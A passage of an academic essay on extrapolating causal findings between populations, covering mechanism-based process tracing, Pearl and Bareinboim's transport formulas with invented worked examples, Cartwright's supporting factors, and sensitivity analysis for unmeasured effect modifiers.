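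A mutation pattern across the whole genome identifies a carcinogen better than a single type of mutation that other carcinogens can also cause, because another cause is less likely to produce the whole pattern. In ecancer's *New multidisciplinary approach to identify DNA mutation spectra for carcinogens*, researchers from Singapore and IARC report the first genome-wide mutation data for aflatoxin B1, based on more than 40,000 mutations from four experimental systems, including rodent liver tumours and human cells.

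Climate scientists reason similarly, and Steel discusses the philosopher Wendy Parker's account of their work. Extra greenhouse gas warms the lower atmosphere and cools the stratosphere above it, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. The pattern of temperature change therefore helps identify the cause, which the amount of warming alone could not do.

A fingerprint lets investigators learn about stages they cannot observe in the target, without running the forbidden experiment there. But they need to know what else in the target could leave the same trace, and that is causal knowledge about the target. This was manageable in the aflatoxin case because the main alternative cause was a well-known virus that researchers could test for.

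### Oil leases and unexamined mechanisms

Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, calls Steel's method the best analysis of extrapolation so far, but thinks some extrapolations do not need it. His example is the Gulf of Mexico oil-lease auctions, where bidders do not know how much oil lies under a tract, but the oil is worth roughly the same to any of them. Economists call this a common-value auction, and it can lead to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder pays too much.

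Suppose a tract is worth $50 million and five companies estimate its value at $30, $40, $50, $60 and $70 million. The average estimate is correct. If each company bids 10 per cent less than its own estimate, the most optimistic one wins with a bid of $63 million and loses $13 million. A company that understood the problem would bid much less, because it would realise that it wins mainly when its estimate is too high.

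When economists applied laboratory findings about the winner's curse to the oil leases, they did not have to work out what goes on in a bidder's mind between receiving an estimate and naming a price. Guala thinks such parts of a mechanism can remain unexamined if there are "good reasons to believe that they are analogously instantiated" in the laboratory and outside it.

Williamson's reply, that similarity is enough however researchers show it, does not help Steel, because Steel's first step is to learn how the mechanism works in the source. But the auctions fit Steel's second step fairly well. A bidder's thoughts can affect the sale only through the bid, so the bid is a bottleneck, and economists can observe it both in the laboratory and in the Gulf. On this reading, Guala's example shows that investigators can sometimes leave the early stages of the source mechanism unexplored as well,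 if they have reason to think that everything important passes through a late stage they can observe.

*Common Values, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Endogenous Entry*, a later analysis of American offshore lease auctions, provides one of these good reasons by finding evidence of common values in the actual bids. The evidence became clear only after the analysis allowed for differences between auctions that did not appear in the data. Common values make the winner's curse possible, but the finding does not establish that oil companies fall for it.

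Auctions are also unusually favourable to extrapolation, because a regulator can make the target resemble the source by writing the rules of the real auction to match the experiment. A toxicologist cannot change the human liver in this way. Russo describes how the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, prepared to sell broadcasting licences in 1993 and 1994. Experimenters tried several auction designs in the laboratory, and the Commission used the one they selected, with the expected results.

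According to Russo, Steel objects that Guala, in his earlier account, says too little about where and how to compare the mechanisms, and leaves the success of each extrapolation as a further hypothesis to test in the target. Steel has conceded that comparative process tracing is a kind of argument by analogy. Russo regards the remaining dispute as a matter of detail. That seems right for auctions, but less clearly so when no one can test the hypothesis in the target before acting on it.

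### Programmes that change what they act on

With many social programmes, researchers cannot observe the relevant mechanism in the target population before the programme begins. People had been eating aflatoxin for generations before anyone compared their livers with those of rats, so researchers could study its effects in humans. Khosrowi contrasts this with a plan to hand out free insecticide-treated bed nets in a place that has never had them. The nets prevent malaria only if people hang them properly, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Researchers cannot learn from surveys of the new place how people will use the nets, because no one there has one yet.

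Khosrowi suggests other ways to examine parts of the chain. Researchers can test the insecticide on local mosquitoes, much as toxicologists test human cells in a dish, and can ask residents what they would do with a net. The answers may be unreliable, because people misjudge their own future behaviour or say whatever will get them the nets. Asking is still better than assuming that the new population will behave like the old one.

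Steel himself raises a harder problem, which he calls structure-altering interventions. These change the mechanism they were supposed to work through, so an account of a society that was correct before the intervention may be wrong afterwards. The Lucas critique in economics describes a version of this problem. A statistical model may forecast the economy well but fail once a government acts on it, because people then change how they make decisions. Bodies react to interventions too, as the rats did when their livers made more of the enzyme that compactin blocks. But that reaction was a regular part of rat biology, which Endo could trace and then look for in other species.

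Steel's example comes from the anthropologist James Scott's study of a Malaysian village where a government irrigation project let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first almost everyone gained, from large landowners to poor villagers who lived on wages from field work. But farmers now had to bring in the first harvest quickly to plant the second. Landowners found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire labourers, and the poorer villagers' wages fell.

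The change affected more than wages. When landowners needed many workers at harvest, they had maintained goodwill with feasts for the whole village, bonuses for labourers and tenancy agreements that made allowances for a bad crop. Once they could rent machines, they had less reason to do so, and these customs declined along with the demand for labour.

An evaluator measuring incomes during the first good seasons could have found a real benefit to the poor and recommended the same scheme for a similar village nearby. Even if the evaluator had compared the two villages stage by stage before the second scheme began, they might have found no important difference. They could have foreseen what followed only by including the landowners' response to a rushed harvest among the stages, and no one in the second village had yet had to rush a harvest.

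## Carrying effects over with causal diagrams and reweighting

Steel's method can establish that an effect exists in the target population and which direction it takes, but not its size. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a formal approach that can sometimes supply the size. An analyst draws a diagram of the causes at work and marks where the source and target populations may differ. The analyst then works out whether experiments in the source and observations of the target are together enough to calculate the effect in the target. If they are, the method produces an equation for calculating it, called a transport formula.

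Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that earlier writers mostly listed "threats", meaning things that might go wrong when researchers apply a finding to a new setting. They want researchers to state assumptions that, if true, would justify applying it there. They suspect that researchers prefer to list threats because doing so looks prudent, while stating assumptions invites criticism.

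### Arrows, interventions and selection nodes

Suppose that a treatment helps people recover from an illness, and that older people recover less often but are more likely to seek the treatment. The causal diagram has three arrows: treatment → recovery, age → recovery and age → treatment. Each variable has an equation that determines its value from the variables with arrows into it and from background factors outside the diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim treat each equation as a mechanism that stays the same unless someone intervenes on it. The analyst does not have to write the equations down. The strongest claims in the diagram are the missing arrows, since each missing arrow means that one variable has no direct influence on another.

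Some invented figures will serve for the rest of the example.

| Patients | Recover untreated | Recover treated | Gain | Share of source | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 60% | 70% | 10 points | 70% | 20% |
| Older | 40% | 42% | 2 points | 30% | 80% |

In a hypothetical source population, a quarter of people choose the treatment. Nine in ten of those who choose it are older, compared with one in ten of the rest. About 45 per cent of the treated and 58 per cent of the untreated recover, so the treatment looks harmful even though it helps both age groups.

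Pearl's do-operator distinguishes what one observes from what an intervention would cause. P(y | x) is the share of people with outcome y among those who happened to take treatment x. P(y | do(x)) is the share who would have that outcome if everyone received x. To calculate it, the analyst deletes the equation that determines who takes the treatment, sets the treatment to x for everyone and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the diagram, this erases the arrow from age to treatment. A randomised trial does the same in practice, because chance, rather than the patient's choice, determines who gets the treatment.

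Pearl and Bareinboim represent two populations in one diagram by adding selection nodes, usually drawn as squares. A selection node pointing at age means that whatever determines people's ages may differ between the source and target populations. If no selection node points at recovery, the analyst assumes that age, treatment and the background factors produce recovery in the same way in both. An analyst who knew nothing about what the populations had in common would have to point a selection node at every variable, and could then use nothing from the source experiment.

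### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect at each age. They want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the two cities differ only in age, the answer is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z).

The asterisk marks the target population, so the left side is the share of New Yorkers who would have outcome y if all of them received treatment x. On the right, P(y | do(x), z) is the share with outcome y among people of age z whom the trial assigned to x. P\*(z) is the share of New Yorkers who are of age z, which a census can supply. These two quantities are multiplied for each age group, and Σz denotes the sum of the results.

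With the figures in the table, (0.2 × 70) + (0.8 × 42) = 47.6 per cent of the target population would recover with the treatment. Without it, (0.2 × 60) + (0.8 × 40) = 44 per cent would. The treatment raises recovery by 3.6 percentage points in the target. In the source it raises recovery by (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 2) = 7.6 percentage points, so a health service that relied on the trial's average would expect more than twice the real benefit.

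Analysts often reach the same figure by reweighting the trial's participants until they resemble the target population. Each older participant would get a weight of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and each younger one 0.2/0.7, or about 0.3. Reweighting is convenient when the populations differ in many characteristics at once, but it makes the estimate depend more heavily on fewer people. Older patients made up three-tenths of the trial but account for four-fifths of the weight, so a few chance recoveries among them change the estimate more. If the trial had enrolled nobody over 80, no weighting could make up for their absence.

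The calculation is the same one that corrects the average in the carotid surgery example, and Pearl and Bareinboim point out that demographers have adjusted figures this way for about a century. They add a test of when the adjustment is correct. After every arrow into the treatment is erased, no open path should connect a selection node to the outcome once the treatment and the measured characteristics are known. In the age example, the only path from the selection node runs through age, so adjusting for age is enough. A selection node that points only at the treatment does not invalidate the adjustment. New Yorkers may be more eager for the treatment than Angelenos, but random assignment in the trial removes the influence of people's own choices.

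### When the variable is only a proxy

Suppose the researchers recorded scores on a language test but not age. The score does not affect recovery and is related to it only because it reflects age. For simplicity, assume that in the source every younger patient scores low and every older patient scores high. Low scorers then gain 10 points from the treatment and high scorers gain 2. In the target, 20 per cent of people score low and 80 per cent score high. Reweighting by score gives 3.6 points again.

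This is correct if the scores differ because the target is older. But the target might have the same ages as the source, 70 per cent younger and 30 per cent older, and its people might simply learn the language sooner. Out of every 100 people there, the 80 high scorers would then be 50 younger people and 30 older ones. Their average gain would be

((50 × 10) + (30 × 2)) / 80 = 7 points,

not 2. The gain in the whole target population would be (0.2 × 10) + (0.8 × 7) = 7.6 points, exactly as in the source. The correct transport formula is then just P\*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x)), and the adjustment that looked like the careful thing to do has halved the answer.

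The trial results and test scores are identical in the two cases, so collecting more of either would not help. The choice between 3.6 and 7.6 depends on whether the selection node belongs at age or at language skill, and the analyst has to learn that from another source. Data on ages in the target population would settle the question, but an analyst would look for them only after suspecting that age mattered.

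### When the treatment changes the variable

A characteristic that the treatment alters needs a different formula. Pearl and Bareinboim use the example of a biological marker that lies between a treatment and a disease, much as cholesterol does between some drugs and heart disease. Suppose that, with or without the drug, 70 per cent of patients recover if the marker is under control and 40 per cent if it is not. In the source population, the marker is under control in 80 per cent of patients with the drug and 30 per cent without it. Therefore, 64 per cent of patients recover with the drug and 49 per cent without it, a gain of 15 percentage points.

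Suppose that in the target the drug controls the marker in only 50 per cent of those who take it, and the figure without the drug is still 30 per cent. An analyst who treated the marker like age would compare treated and untreated patients at each level of the marker, find no difference, and conclude that the drug does nothing in any population. The correct formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | x),

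where P\*(z | x) is the share of people at marker level z among those in the target who take treatment x. Recovery in the target comes to (0.5 × 70) + (0.5 × 40) = 55 per cent with the drug and 49 per cent without it, a gain of 6 points.

That figure depends on several assumptions. Recovery at a given level of the marker must be the same in both populations, and nothing unmeasured must affect both the marker and recovery. People in the target population who choose the drug must not differ from those who don't in ways that affect the marker. If they do, researchers can run a small trial in the target population that measures only the marker, an option Pearl and Bareinboim mention as more expensive.

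This is close to Steel's comparison at a late stage, with DNA adducts as the marker and liver cancer as the outcome, but it also estimates the size of the effect. Like Steel's comparison, it fails when populations differ in what happens after the marker. Rats given an anti-inflammatory drug had adducts but no tumours, so for a population like them the analyst would need a selection node at the tumours themselves. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, show that no formula can carry the effect over in the simplest diagram of this kind, where the populations may differ in how the outcome arises and unmeasured factors affect both treatment and outcome. Without those unmeasured factors, one could calculate the effect from observations of the target alone, which would make the source experiment unnecessary. Khosrowi argues that econometricians'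 strategies for extrapolation have this problem, known as the extrapolator's circle.

The marker formula would not have helped the Bangladesh project either. The natural marker was whether a child ate the supplement in addition to ordinary meals and, as with the bed nets, nobody could observe this before the project began.

Larger diagrams take more steps to analyze. Pearl's do-calculus consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain the do-operator. The analyst starts with the effect in the target and tries to rewrite it so that no term contains both a selection node and a do. Researchers can then estimate the terms with a do from experiments in the source, and the terms with a selection node from observations of the target. Bareinboim and Pearl's *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives an algorithm that automates the search.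 If the algorithm finds no formula, none exists under the diagram's assumptions. A formula also saves work because it contains only the quantities that researchers need. In one of Bareinboim and Pearl's examples, researchers don't need to measure two of the variables in the diagram.

### How much the diagram requires one to know

Pearl and Bareinboim consider this to be knowledge of mechanisms. In their 2011 paper, they describe carrying an effect over as "requiring knowledge of the mechanisms, or processes, through which differences come about". An analyst who leaves the selection node off recovery claims that the same mechanism produces recovery in both cities. On this reading, they have restated Williamson's demand for similar mechanisms more exactly, with the advantage that the diagram shows which mechanisms must be similar and which may differ.

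The diagram can also seem to require much less than that. It does not specify the equation for each variable. An analyst can calculate the 3.6 points without knowing why older patients gain less, whether because their livers process the drug differently or because they forget to take it. The analyst needs to know where the populations differ and which relationships stay the same, but not how those relationships come about. If a mechanism consists of organised parts and activities, a diagram of age, treatment and recovery contains hardly any mechanism.

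The second reading describes the diagram better, but it leaves open what would justify drawing it. Researchers may understand the biological reasons why age changes the response to a drug and have reason to think that ageing works the same way in both cities. Or they may have seen the same age-specific effects in trials in a dozen other cities and expect them in the next one. This is simple induction on age groups instead of on the average. It is often safer, because a known difference no longer distorts the result, but the formula doesn't justify the induction. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge in a footnote that the deeper question is why anyone should expect age-specific effects to be the same across populations.

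Not knowing how the effects arise also limits which results can be carried over, because the formulas cover the worst case, in which any variable might change the effect of any other. Pearl and Bareinboim note that an analyst who can assume more, for instance that certain variables do not interact, may be able to carry over results that the diagram alone would not allow. If a drug were known to add the same number of points at every age, a difference in ages between the two cities would not matter. Justifying such an assumption usually requires some understanding of what the drug does.

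They concede that a diagram with selection nodes requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram, and that analysts may have only part of it. They reply that the method still helps analysts find out which knowledge is missing.

### The factors that a cause needs

Nancy Cartwright arrives at a related demand from the side of public policy. Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, distinguishes the claim that a programme works somewhere, which a good trial can establish, from the claim that it will work for us. She writes the outcome for each person as

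Y = a + bX + W.

X is the programme, b is how much the programme contributes for that person, a is the person's starting point, and W is the contribution of other causes. A trial estimates the average of b among its participants. Cartwright argues that b varies because most programmes need supporting factors to produce their effect, and b depends on whether those factors are in place.

The Mexican programme Progresa paid mothers who, among other things, took part in prenatal care and had their children's nutrition monitored, and many countries copied it. Cartwright reports that its founder, Santiago Levy, thinks many places that want such programmes are unsuitable, some because they lack the clinics. Suppose, with invented numbers, that payments raise attendance at check-ups by 20 percentage points among families near a clinic and have no effect on the rest. The average effect is then 18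 points in a source population where 90 per cent of families live near a clinic, but only 5 points in a target population where 25 per cent do.

Cartwright shows that the average effect carries over unchanged only if every combination of supporting factors is equally common in both populations, or by numerical coincidence. If the frequencies differ but researchers know them, they can use the transport formula, with z standing for a combination of factors instead of an age group. But ten factors that are each either present or absent make 1,024 combinations, and few trials could estimate an effect for each.

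Researchers therefore fall back on characteristics that are easy to list. Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment, studied families who had the chance to move out of public housing. Its investigators advised applying the results only to families with similar homes, surroundings and reasons for wanting to move. Cartwright calls this list a "potpourri". She argues that such characteristics at best indicate that the real supporting factors are present, and that someone has to explain why they should. The language test had the same problem. She also thinks a government should look for the mix of families in which the programme does the most good, rather than try to match the mix in the source population.

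Even with every supporting factor in place, an effect carries over only if the same causal law holds in both populations, and Cartwright argues that a trial in one is no evidence that it holds in the other. She gives the example of three toasters on sale in Oxford, which all make toast but which she doubts have the same internal structure. An analyst who leaves the selection node off the outcome assumes that the same law produces the outcome in both populations. That may be true, but the analyst needs evidence for it.

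She thinks the trouble with the Bangladesh project was that mothers and project food played different roles there than in the other country, not that supporting factors were missing. The planners knew that teaching mothers about nutrition would achieve little without food, and they provided food. But in Bangladesh, project food was often not extra food, and mothers often did not control what their children ate. A law about what happens when "mothers" receive "project food" therefore failed to carry over, though a more abstract law, about extra food and whoever controls the household's meals, may have held in both countries.

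This difficulty affects anyone who uses diagrams, because it arises when the analyst chooses variables, before the calculation starts. Two populations can have the same value of a variable called "received food" while different things are happening to the children. Deaton and Cartwright (2017) conclude in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* that trials can support useful predictions only when combined with other methods and theory, as part of an effort to discover "why things work".

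### Modifiers that nobody measured

In medical statistics, an effect modifier is a characteristic that changes the size or direction of a treatment's effect, as age does in the example above. In May 2026, the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, whose members study the effects of medicines in large populations, endorsed guidance on reweighting by Adamson, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*. The central assumption, they write, is that researchers have measured and adjusted for every effect modifier that differs between the two populations. They recommend selection diagrams for identifying these modifiers and warn that unmeasured differences between health systems remain a source of uncertainty.

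*Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that random assignment deals with unmeasured factors that might make a trial's treated and untreated groups differ, but not with unmeasured factors that make people in the trial respond differently from people elsewhere. Researchers cannot detect this second problem in the data they have, which is why *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework Using the Proxy Pattern–Mixture Model* describes the influence of unmeasured modifiers as "untestable".

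Researchers choose the characteristics to adjust for in different ways. In *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues (2025) found 64 studies up to December 2024 that had carried an estimated effect to another population. Only 20 addressed a practical question, and the rest mainly introduced new methods. Among the 20, Berkowitz and colleagues (2019) chose their variables from earlier research and a selection diagram, while Barker and colleagues (2022) used an algorithm that picks variables by their statistical behaviour in the data. Such an algorithm may find good predictors of the effect in the source population, but it cannot distinguish age from a language score that happens to correlate with age.

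Since nobody can rule out an unmeasured modifier, statisticians recommend a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong such a modifier would have to be to change the conclusion. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) gives the example of a modifier strong enough to turn a benefit into a harm. In simple cases, the error equals the modifier's influence on the effect multiplied by the difference in how common the modifier is in the study and target populations. In the invented example, age changes the gain by 8 points and older people are 50 percentage points more common in the target, so ignoring age produces an error of 8 × 0.5 = 4 points. An unmeasured characteristic 40 percentage points more common in the target would have to lower the gain by 9 points in people who have it to eliminate the remaining 3.6 points.

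Whether that is plausible is a matter of judgement. Huang (2022), in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, proposes using measured characteristics as benchmarks. An unmeasured characteristic would have to matter almost as much as age to cancel the benefit here, which might reassure a doctor who thinks age is by far the most important influence. But the comparison depends on which characteristics researchers already know about. A benchmark based on what they knew about TGN1412 before 2006 would not have suggested that certain cells carry its receptor in humans but not in monkeys.

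*A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications* (2022) strongly recommended such checks and reported that applied researchers had not widely adopted them. More recently, *RWE Submission for European Regulators and Payers* advised drug companies to name the plausible effect modifiers in advance and to plan how they will test the result against different choices. Adamson and colleagues also want more studies that compare reweighted estimates with what happens in the target population.

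*Transporting results from a trial to an external target population* (2025) compares how well buprenorphine-naloxone and extended-release naltrexone prevent relapse in people with opioid addiction. The researchers suspected that taking part in the trial had made patients stick to their treatment better than they would in ordinary care. They had no data on this in the target population, so they ran a sensitivity analysis with a range of assumptions about how much less consistently patients there would take each drug. The estimated advantage of buprenorphine-naloxone grew by 3 to 6 percentage points. Reweighting by the patients' characteristics could not have revealed this, because the difference came from the trial's effect on the patients. The researchers knew to look for it because they had thought about how taking part in a trial changes people's behaviour.

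## Doubts about mechanisms, and ways to do without them

Researchers need to know roughly how a treatment works, whether they compare mechanisms stage by stage or draw a diagram and reweight. Howick and colleagues think doctors and scientists rarely know this well enough. They argue that Steel's method falls into the extrapolator's circle, and they raise three other objections: knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete or wrong, researchers gain it in artificial conditions, and mechanisms can behave paradoxically. Only some of their examples involve extrapolating a finding from one population to another. In the rest, people predicted a treatment's effect before anyone had found it in any population.

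### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat

Their main example is a prediction of this second kind. After a heart attack, many people have extra beats in the lower chambers of the heart, and doctors believed that these raised the risk of sudden death. Antiarrhythmic drugs reduce the number of extra beats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. They understood much of the chain well, including how the body absorbs such drugs and carries them to the heart.

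The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs prevented deaths. According to Howick and colleagues, the investigators randomly assigned 1,827 heart-attack patients to encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo. Ten months later they stopped the drugs because of excess deaths. Among patients taking encainide or flecainide, 4.5 per cent had died of an arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2 per cent of those taking the placebo, or about one extra death for every 30 patients treated. The drugs had triggered a second, unsuspected mechanism that made death more likely.

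CAST was not a failed extrapolation, because nobody had shown in an earlier group of patients that the drugs prevented deaths. Thalidomide and sildenafil are not examples of failed extrapolation either. Doctors prescribed thalidomide for morning sickness before anyone discovered that it caused birth defects, and sildenafil began as a treatment for angina before it became Viagra. Both drugs had unexpected effects, but the surprise did not come from applying a finding from one population to another.

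Williamson takes such errors as support for his own thesis. He would not accept a plausible account of how a drug prevents deaths without evidence that fewer patients die. This is a good answer where researchers can run a trial, but it offers less protection against error in an extrapolation, where such evidence about the target population is weak or missing.

CAST also bears indirectly on extrapolation because it shows how easily experts can mistake a stage for a bottleneck. An investigator using Steel's method might well have compared two groups of patients by their extra beats, a late stage that doctors could measure. The beats could have responded identically in both groups while the second mechanism went unnoticed. Howick and colleagues object that Steel does not explain how to tell sufficient knowledge of a mechanism from knowledge that merely seems sufficient. Williamson replies that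 researchers can show similarity without knowing the details, but this relies on methods that come close to simple induction.

### Laboratory findings and paradoxical reactions

Howick and colleagues illustrate their second objection with St John's wort, a herbal remedy. In the laboratory it increases the activity of the cytochrome P450 enzymes, which play a large part in breaking down about half of known drugs, including many steroids. One would therefore expect people who take it to have less of these steroids in their blood. But a clinical study suggested that their levels of androgenic steroids did not fall, presumably because the body compensates.

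This example does concern extrapolation from the laboratory to patients, although one stage of a mechanism failed to carry over, rather than a treatment's effect on health. It is also a weak example, because it relies on one study of one group of hormones and the explanation of the result is itself a guess about a mechanism. But Howick and colleagues are right to ask why a result from a tightly controlled laboratory experiment should carry over more readily than the result of a clinical trial.

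Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, argue that evidence of correlations and evidence of mechanisms both range from highly artificial to fairly natural. They are answering supporters of mechanisms, who often say that evidence about mechanisms can make up for the unrealistic conditions of trials. Researchers can measure correlations in everyday life as well as in trials with strict protocols, and they learn about mechanisms from autopsies as well as from cells in a dish. Williamson accepts that laboratory findings may fail elsewhere but says that this is a problem for all of science, including trials that exclude many patients.

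Combining the two kinds of evidence helps when they have different weaknesses, and neither side's argument shows otherwise. The objection does not apply to mechanistic evidence that researchers collected in the target population, such as the altered DNA in chimney sweeps and coke-oven workers. It is strongest for a chemical like atrazine, where all the strong evidence about mechanisms comes from experimental systems.

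The third objection concerns drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat. Epilepsy drugs can cause seizures, antidepressants can deepen depression, and antiarrhythmic drugs can cause arrhythmias. Pérez-González and Iranzo add isoprenaline, which acts on receptors in both the heart and the blood vessels and can raise or lower blood pressure and speed up or slow down the heart. These reactions matter for extrapolation because Howick and colleagues count single patients as target populations, and a doctor who knows the average result of a trial does not know which patient will react badly.

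A supporter of mechanisms might say that some undiscovered mechanism explains why a drug helps one patient and harms another. Howick and colleagues object that this assumes determinism, the doctrine that the same conditions always produce the same result, and that determinism needs its own defence. But extrapolation to a large population doesn't require determinism. We can predict roughly how many sixes will come up in 6,000 throws of a die without being able to predict any single throw. Similarly, if a drug caused seizures at random in 2 per cent of patients, a health service could predict the total number well, as long as that rate stayed the same. Prediction is harder if the drug causes seizures only in people with some unrecognised condition, because that condition may be more common in the target population.

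Williamson replies that doctors need clinical studies to discover paradoxical reactions, but can explain them and improve treatment only by understanding the mechanisms. Dragulinescu (2016), in *Mechanisms and Difference-Making*, argues similarly that a result averaged over a population can hide mechanisms with opposite effects, or one mechanism that behaves differently under different feedback conditions. He once thought that mechanisms were no help because knowledge of them is also hard to extrapolate, but he now thinks that combining that knowledge with population studies should reduce the problem. Both replies are good reasons to study mechanisms, but a doctor with a new patient is no better off until someone identifies the condition that separates the patients who benefit from those who do not.

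### One difference against many similarities

Pérez-González and Iranzo conclude that extrapolation does not require evidence about mechanisms, but they think it can still be useful. Such evidence can play a positive role, licensing an extrapolation by showing that the source and target mechanisms are alike in the relevant respects, or a negative one, blocking it by revealing a relevant difference. They trust the negative role far more because one difference is enough to block an extrapolation, while licensing one requires ruling out nearly all the differences that might matter.

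Some invented numbers show how large this asymmetry can be. Suppose that two mechanisms could differ at ten stages, and that each stage has a one in ten chance of an important difference, independently of the others. An investigator who examines six stages and finds them alike still knows nothing about the other four. The chance that all four are alike is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66,

which leaves a one in three chance that something important differs. If the investigator had found a difference at the first stage, there would have been no need to examine the rest.

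Comparing populations at a late stage of the mechanism, as Steel proposes, would shorten the search, but Pérez-González and Iranzo think that investigators often know too little to confirm that the stage is a bottleneck and that earlier differences would show up there. Even when every known stage matches, another mechanism can mask the effect. For example, soldiers on regulated meals lose weight if they exercise more. People who take up exercise to relieve knee pain burn calories by the same mechanism, but exercise also makes them hungry and nobody controls what they eat, so they may not lose weight.

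Williamson would use statistical studies of the target population to check for masking, since these measure the net effect of all the mechanisms. Pérez-González and Iranzo answer that people extrapolate because such studies are scarce. Suppose a nutrition policy worked in a French town, and someone wants to know what it would do for all European children, including those not yet born. Nobody can yet measure its net effect on those future children. Pérez-González and Iranzo accept aflatoxin, cholesterol and benzo[a]pyrene as cases in which similar mechanisms supported an extrapolation, but they know of few such cases in the social sciences, and Steel himself acknowledged that he could not find one there.

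The negative role is less secure than they suggest. They argue that an undiscovered mechanism would make it wrong to block an extrapolation only if it exactly offset the known difference, which would be a remarkable coincidence. That holds for a claim about the precise size of an effect, but a claim that an effect exists can be true despite many differences, because one other working route from cause to outcome is enough. IARC had to reverse its lower rating of DEHP for this reason. Incomplete knowledge can therefore lead people to block a sound extrapolation as well as to accept a bad one.

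Pérez-González and Iranzo could reply that blocking an extrapolation removes one reason to believe in an effect but gives no reason to think the effect is absent. They would be logically right, but when the finding is a warning about a chemical, removing the reason for concern still has consequences.

Benoxaprofen, an anti-inflammatory drug sold as Opren in Europe and Oraflex in the United States, is a better example of the negative role. Howick and colleagues, who take the example from the philosopher John Worrall, report that the drug was effective in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed a number of elderly patients once doctors began prescribing it routinely. The liver breaks benoxaprofen down, and frail old people have reduced liver function. Howick and colleagues think that doctors should have suspected a problem. Even without knowing how the drug relieved inflammation, or how an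 excess of it could kill, doctors could have seen that it might build up in older patients.

The example is a convincing reason for caution, but it depends on hindsight. Old people safely take many drugs that pass through the liver, and a doctor who knew only about liver function would have had the same doubt about all of them. That doubt would have justified testing benoxaprofen in older patients before prescribing it widely to them, but it would not have been enough to predict the deaths.

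Pérez-González and Iranzo also mention the osteoporosis drug abaloparatide, which the European Medicines Agency once declined to approve. They cite the decision as a case in which a difference between mechanisms undermined an extrapolation, but they do not describe the difference or the agency's reasons. A refusal alone is poor evidence for their view, because regulators also turn down drugs whose benefits seem too small, whose risks seem too great or whose trials were unreliable. Benoxaprofen is a much better example, because Howick and colleagues identify the stage at which older patients differ.

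### Differences that can be corrected for

A known difference does not always end the matter. The average amount of a drug in the blood during regular treatment depends on how fast the patient takes it and how fast the body removes it:

average concentration = dose per hour ÷ clearance.

Clearance is the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug each hour. Suppose, with invented figures, that patients take the equivalent of 20 milligrams an hour and that younger adults clear 2 litres an hour. Their average concentration is 10 milligrams per litre. In older patients who clear only half a litre an hour, the same dose produces 40 milligrams per litre, and a quarter of the dose restores the concentration to 10. If the populations differ only in clearance, a doctor can correct for it by changing the dose. Howick and colleagues mention that doctors reduce the dose of growth hormone for adults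 who lack it. A smaller dose might still not have made benoxaprofen safe, since older bodies may also be more sensitive to the same concentration.

Pérez-González and Iranzo maintain that a relevant difference blocks the extrapolation even when researchers know its influence in detail. Researchers may be able to work out what will happen in the target, they say, but they are no longer extrapolating the claim they established in the source. Whether a difference blocks extrapolation depends partly on how researchers state the claim. In the invented trial of younger and older patients, the difference in ages blocked extrapolation of the claim about the average gain, but not of the claims about each age group.

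It also matters whether the claim concerns an effect's existence, direction or size. If half the target population lacks an enzyme that a drug needs, the average benefit may be half as large, but the drug still helps. Williamson argues that the more similar the mechanisms are, the more support they give. This seems more accurate than a rule that any relevant difference removes all support, although some differences do, as the male rats' kidney protein did for d-limonene.

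Knowing how patients differ sometimes lets doctors apply a finding to the right ones. A stroke can result from either a blocked or a burst artery in the brain. Aspirin benefits patients with the first kind of stroke but may harm those with the second, and a CT scan shows which kind a patient has had. Howick and colleagues accept this as a reliable use of mechanisms in extrapolation. It fits neither role neatly, because doctors use the same knowledge to justify the treatment for some patients and rule it out for others.

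Pérez-González and Iranzo would say that mechanisms have only a heuristic role in cases like this. Mechanisms help researchers decide which groups to compare, while the trial results test whether the groups differ. In their example, researchers ran trials of treatments for high blood pressure in different ethnic groups because they had evidence that the mechanisms differed between them. Earlier statistics or ordinary medical experience might have suggested the same division, so they conclude that the evidence about mechanisms was useful but not indispensable.

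The distinction is sound for a group that researchers can test. It is harder to maintain for a target they cannot test, because the reason for dividing people in a certain way is then also part of the reason for expecting the results to carry over. In the language test example, researchers could not tell from the source results whether to divide patients by score or by age.

Correcting for a difference can also introduce a new one. Howick and colleagues imagine a nutrition programme in which husbands and mothers-in-law divert the food. Consultants discover this and arrange for mothers to receive the food directly, but the relatives might resent the change and mistreat the mothers. The consultants would have identified a real difference but still done harm, because they changed the mechanism without knowing how the household would respond.

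### Simple induction as a default

Medicine could hardly manage without some default, because researchers never study the exact people doctors will treat. *Generalisation and extrapolation* (Altman and Bland, 1998) points out that researchers study the patients in a trial to predict what will happen to future patients. The people in a trial can be a small and unusual selection. Howick and colleagues report that researchers sometimes exclude up to 90 per cent of potentially eligible participants, often for poorly explained reasons. A doctor who refused to extrapolate from the trial could do very little for the people excluded from it.

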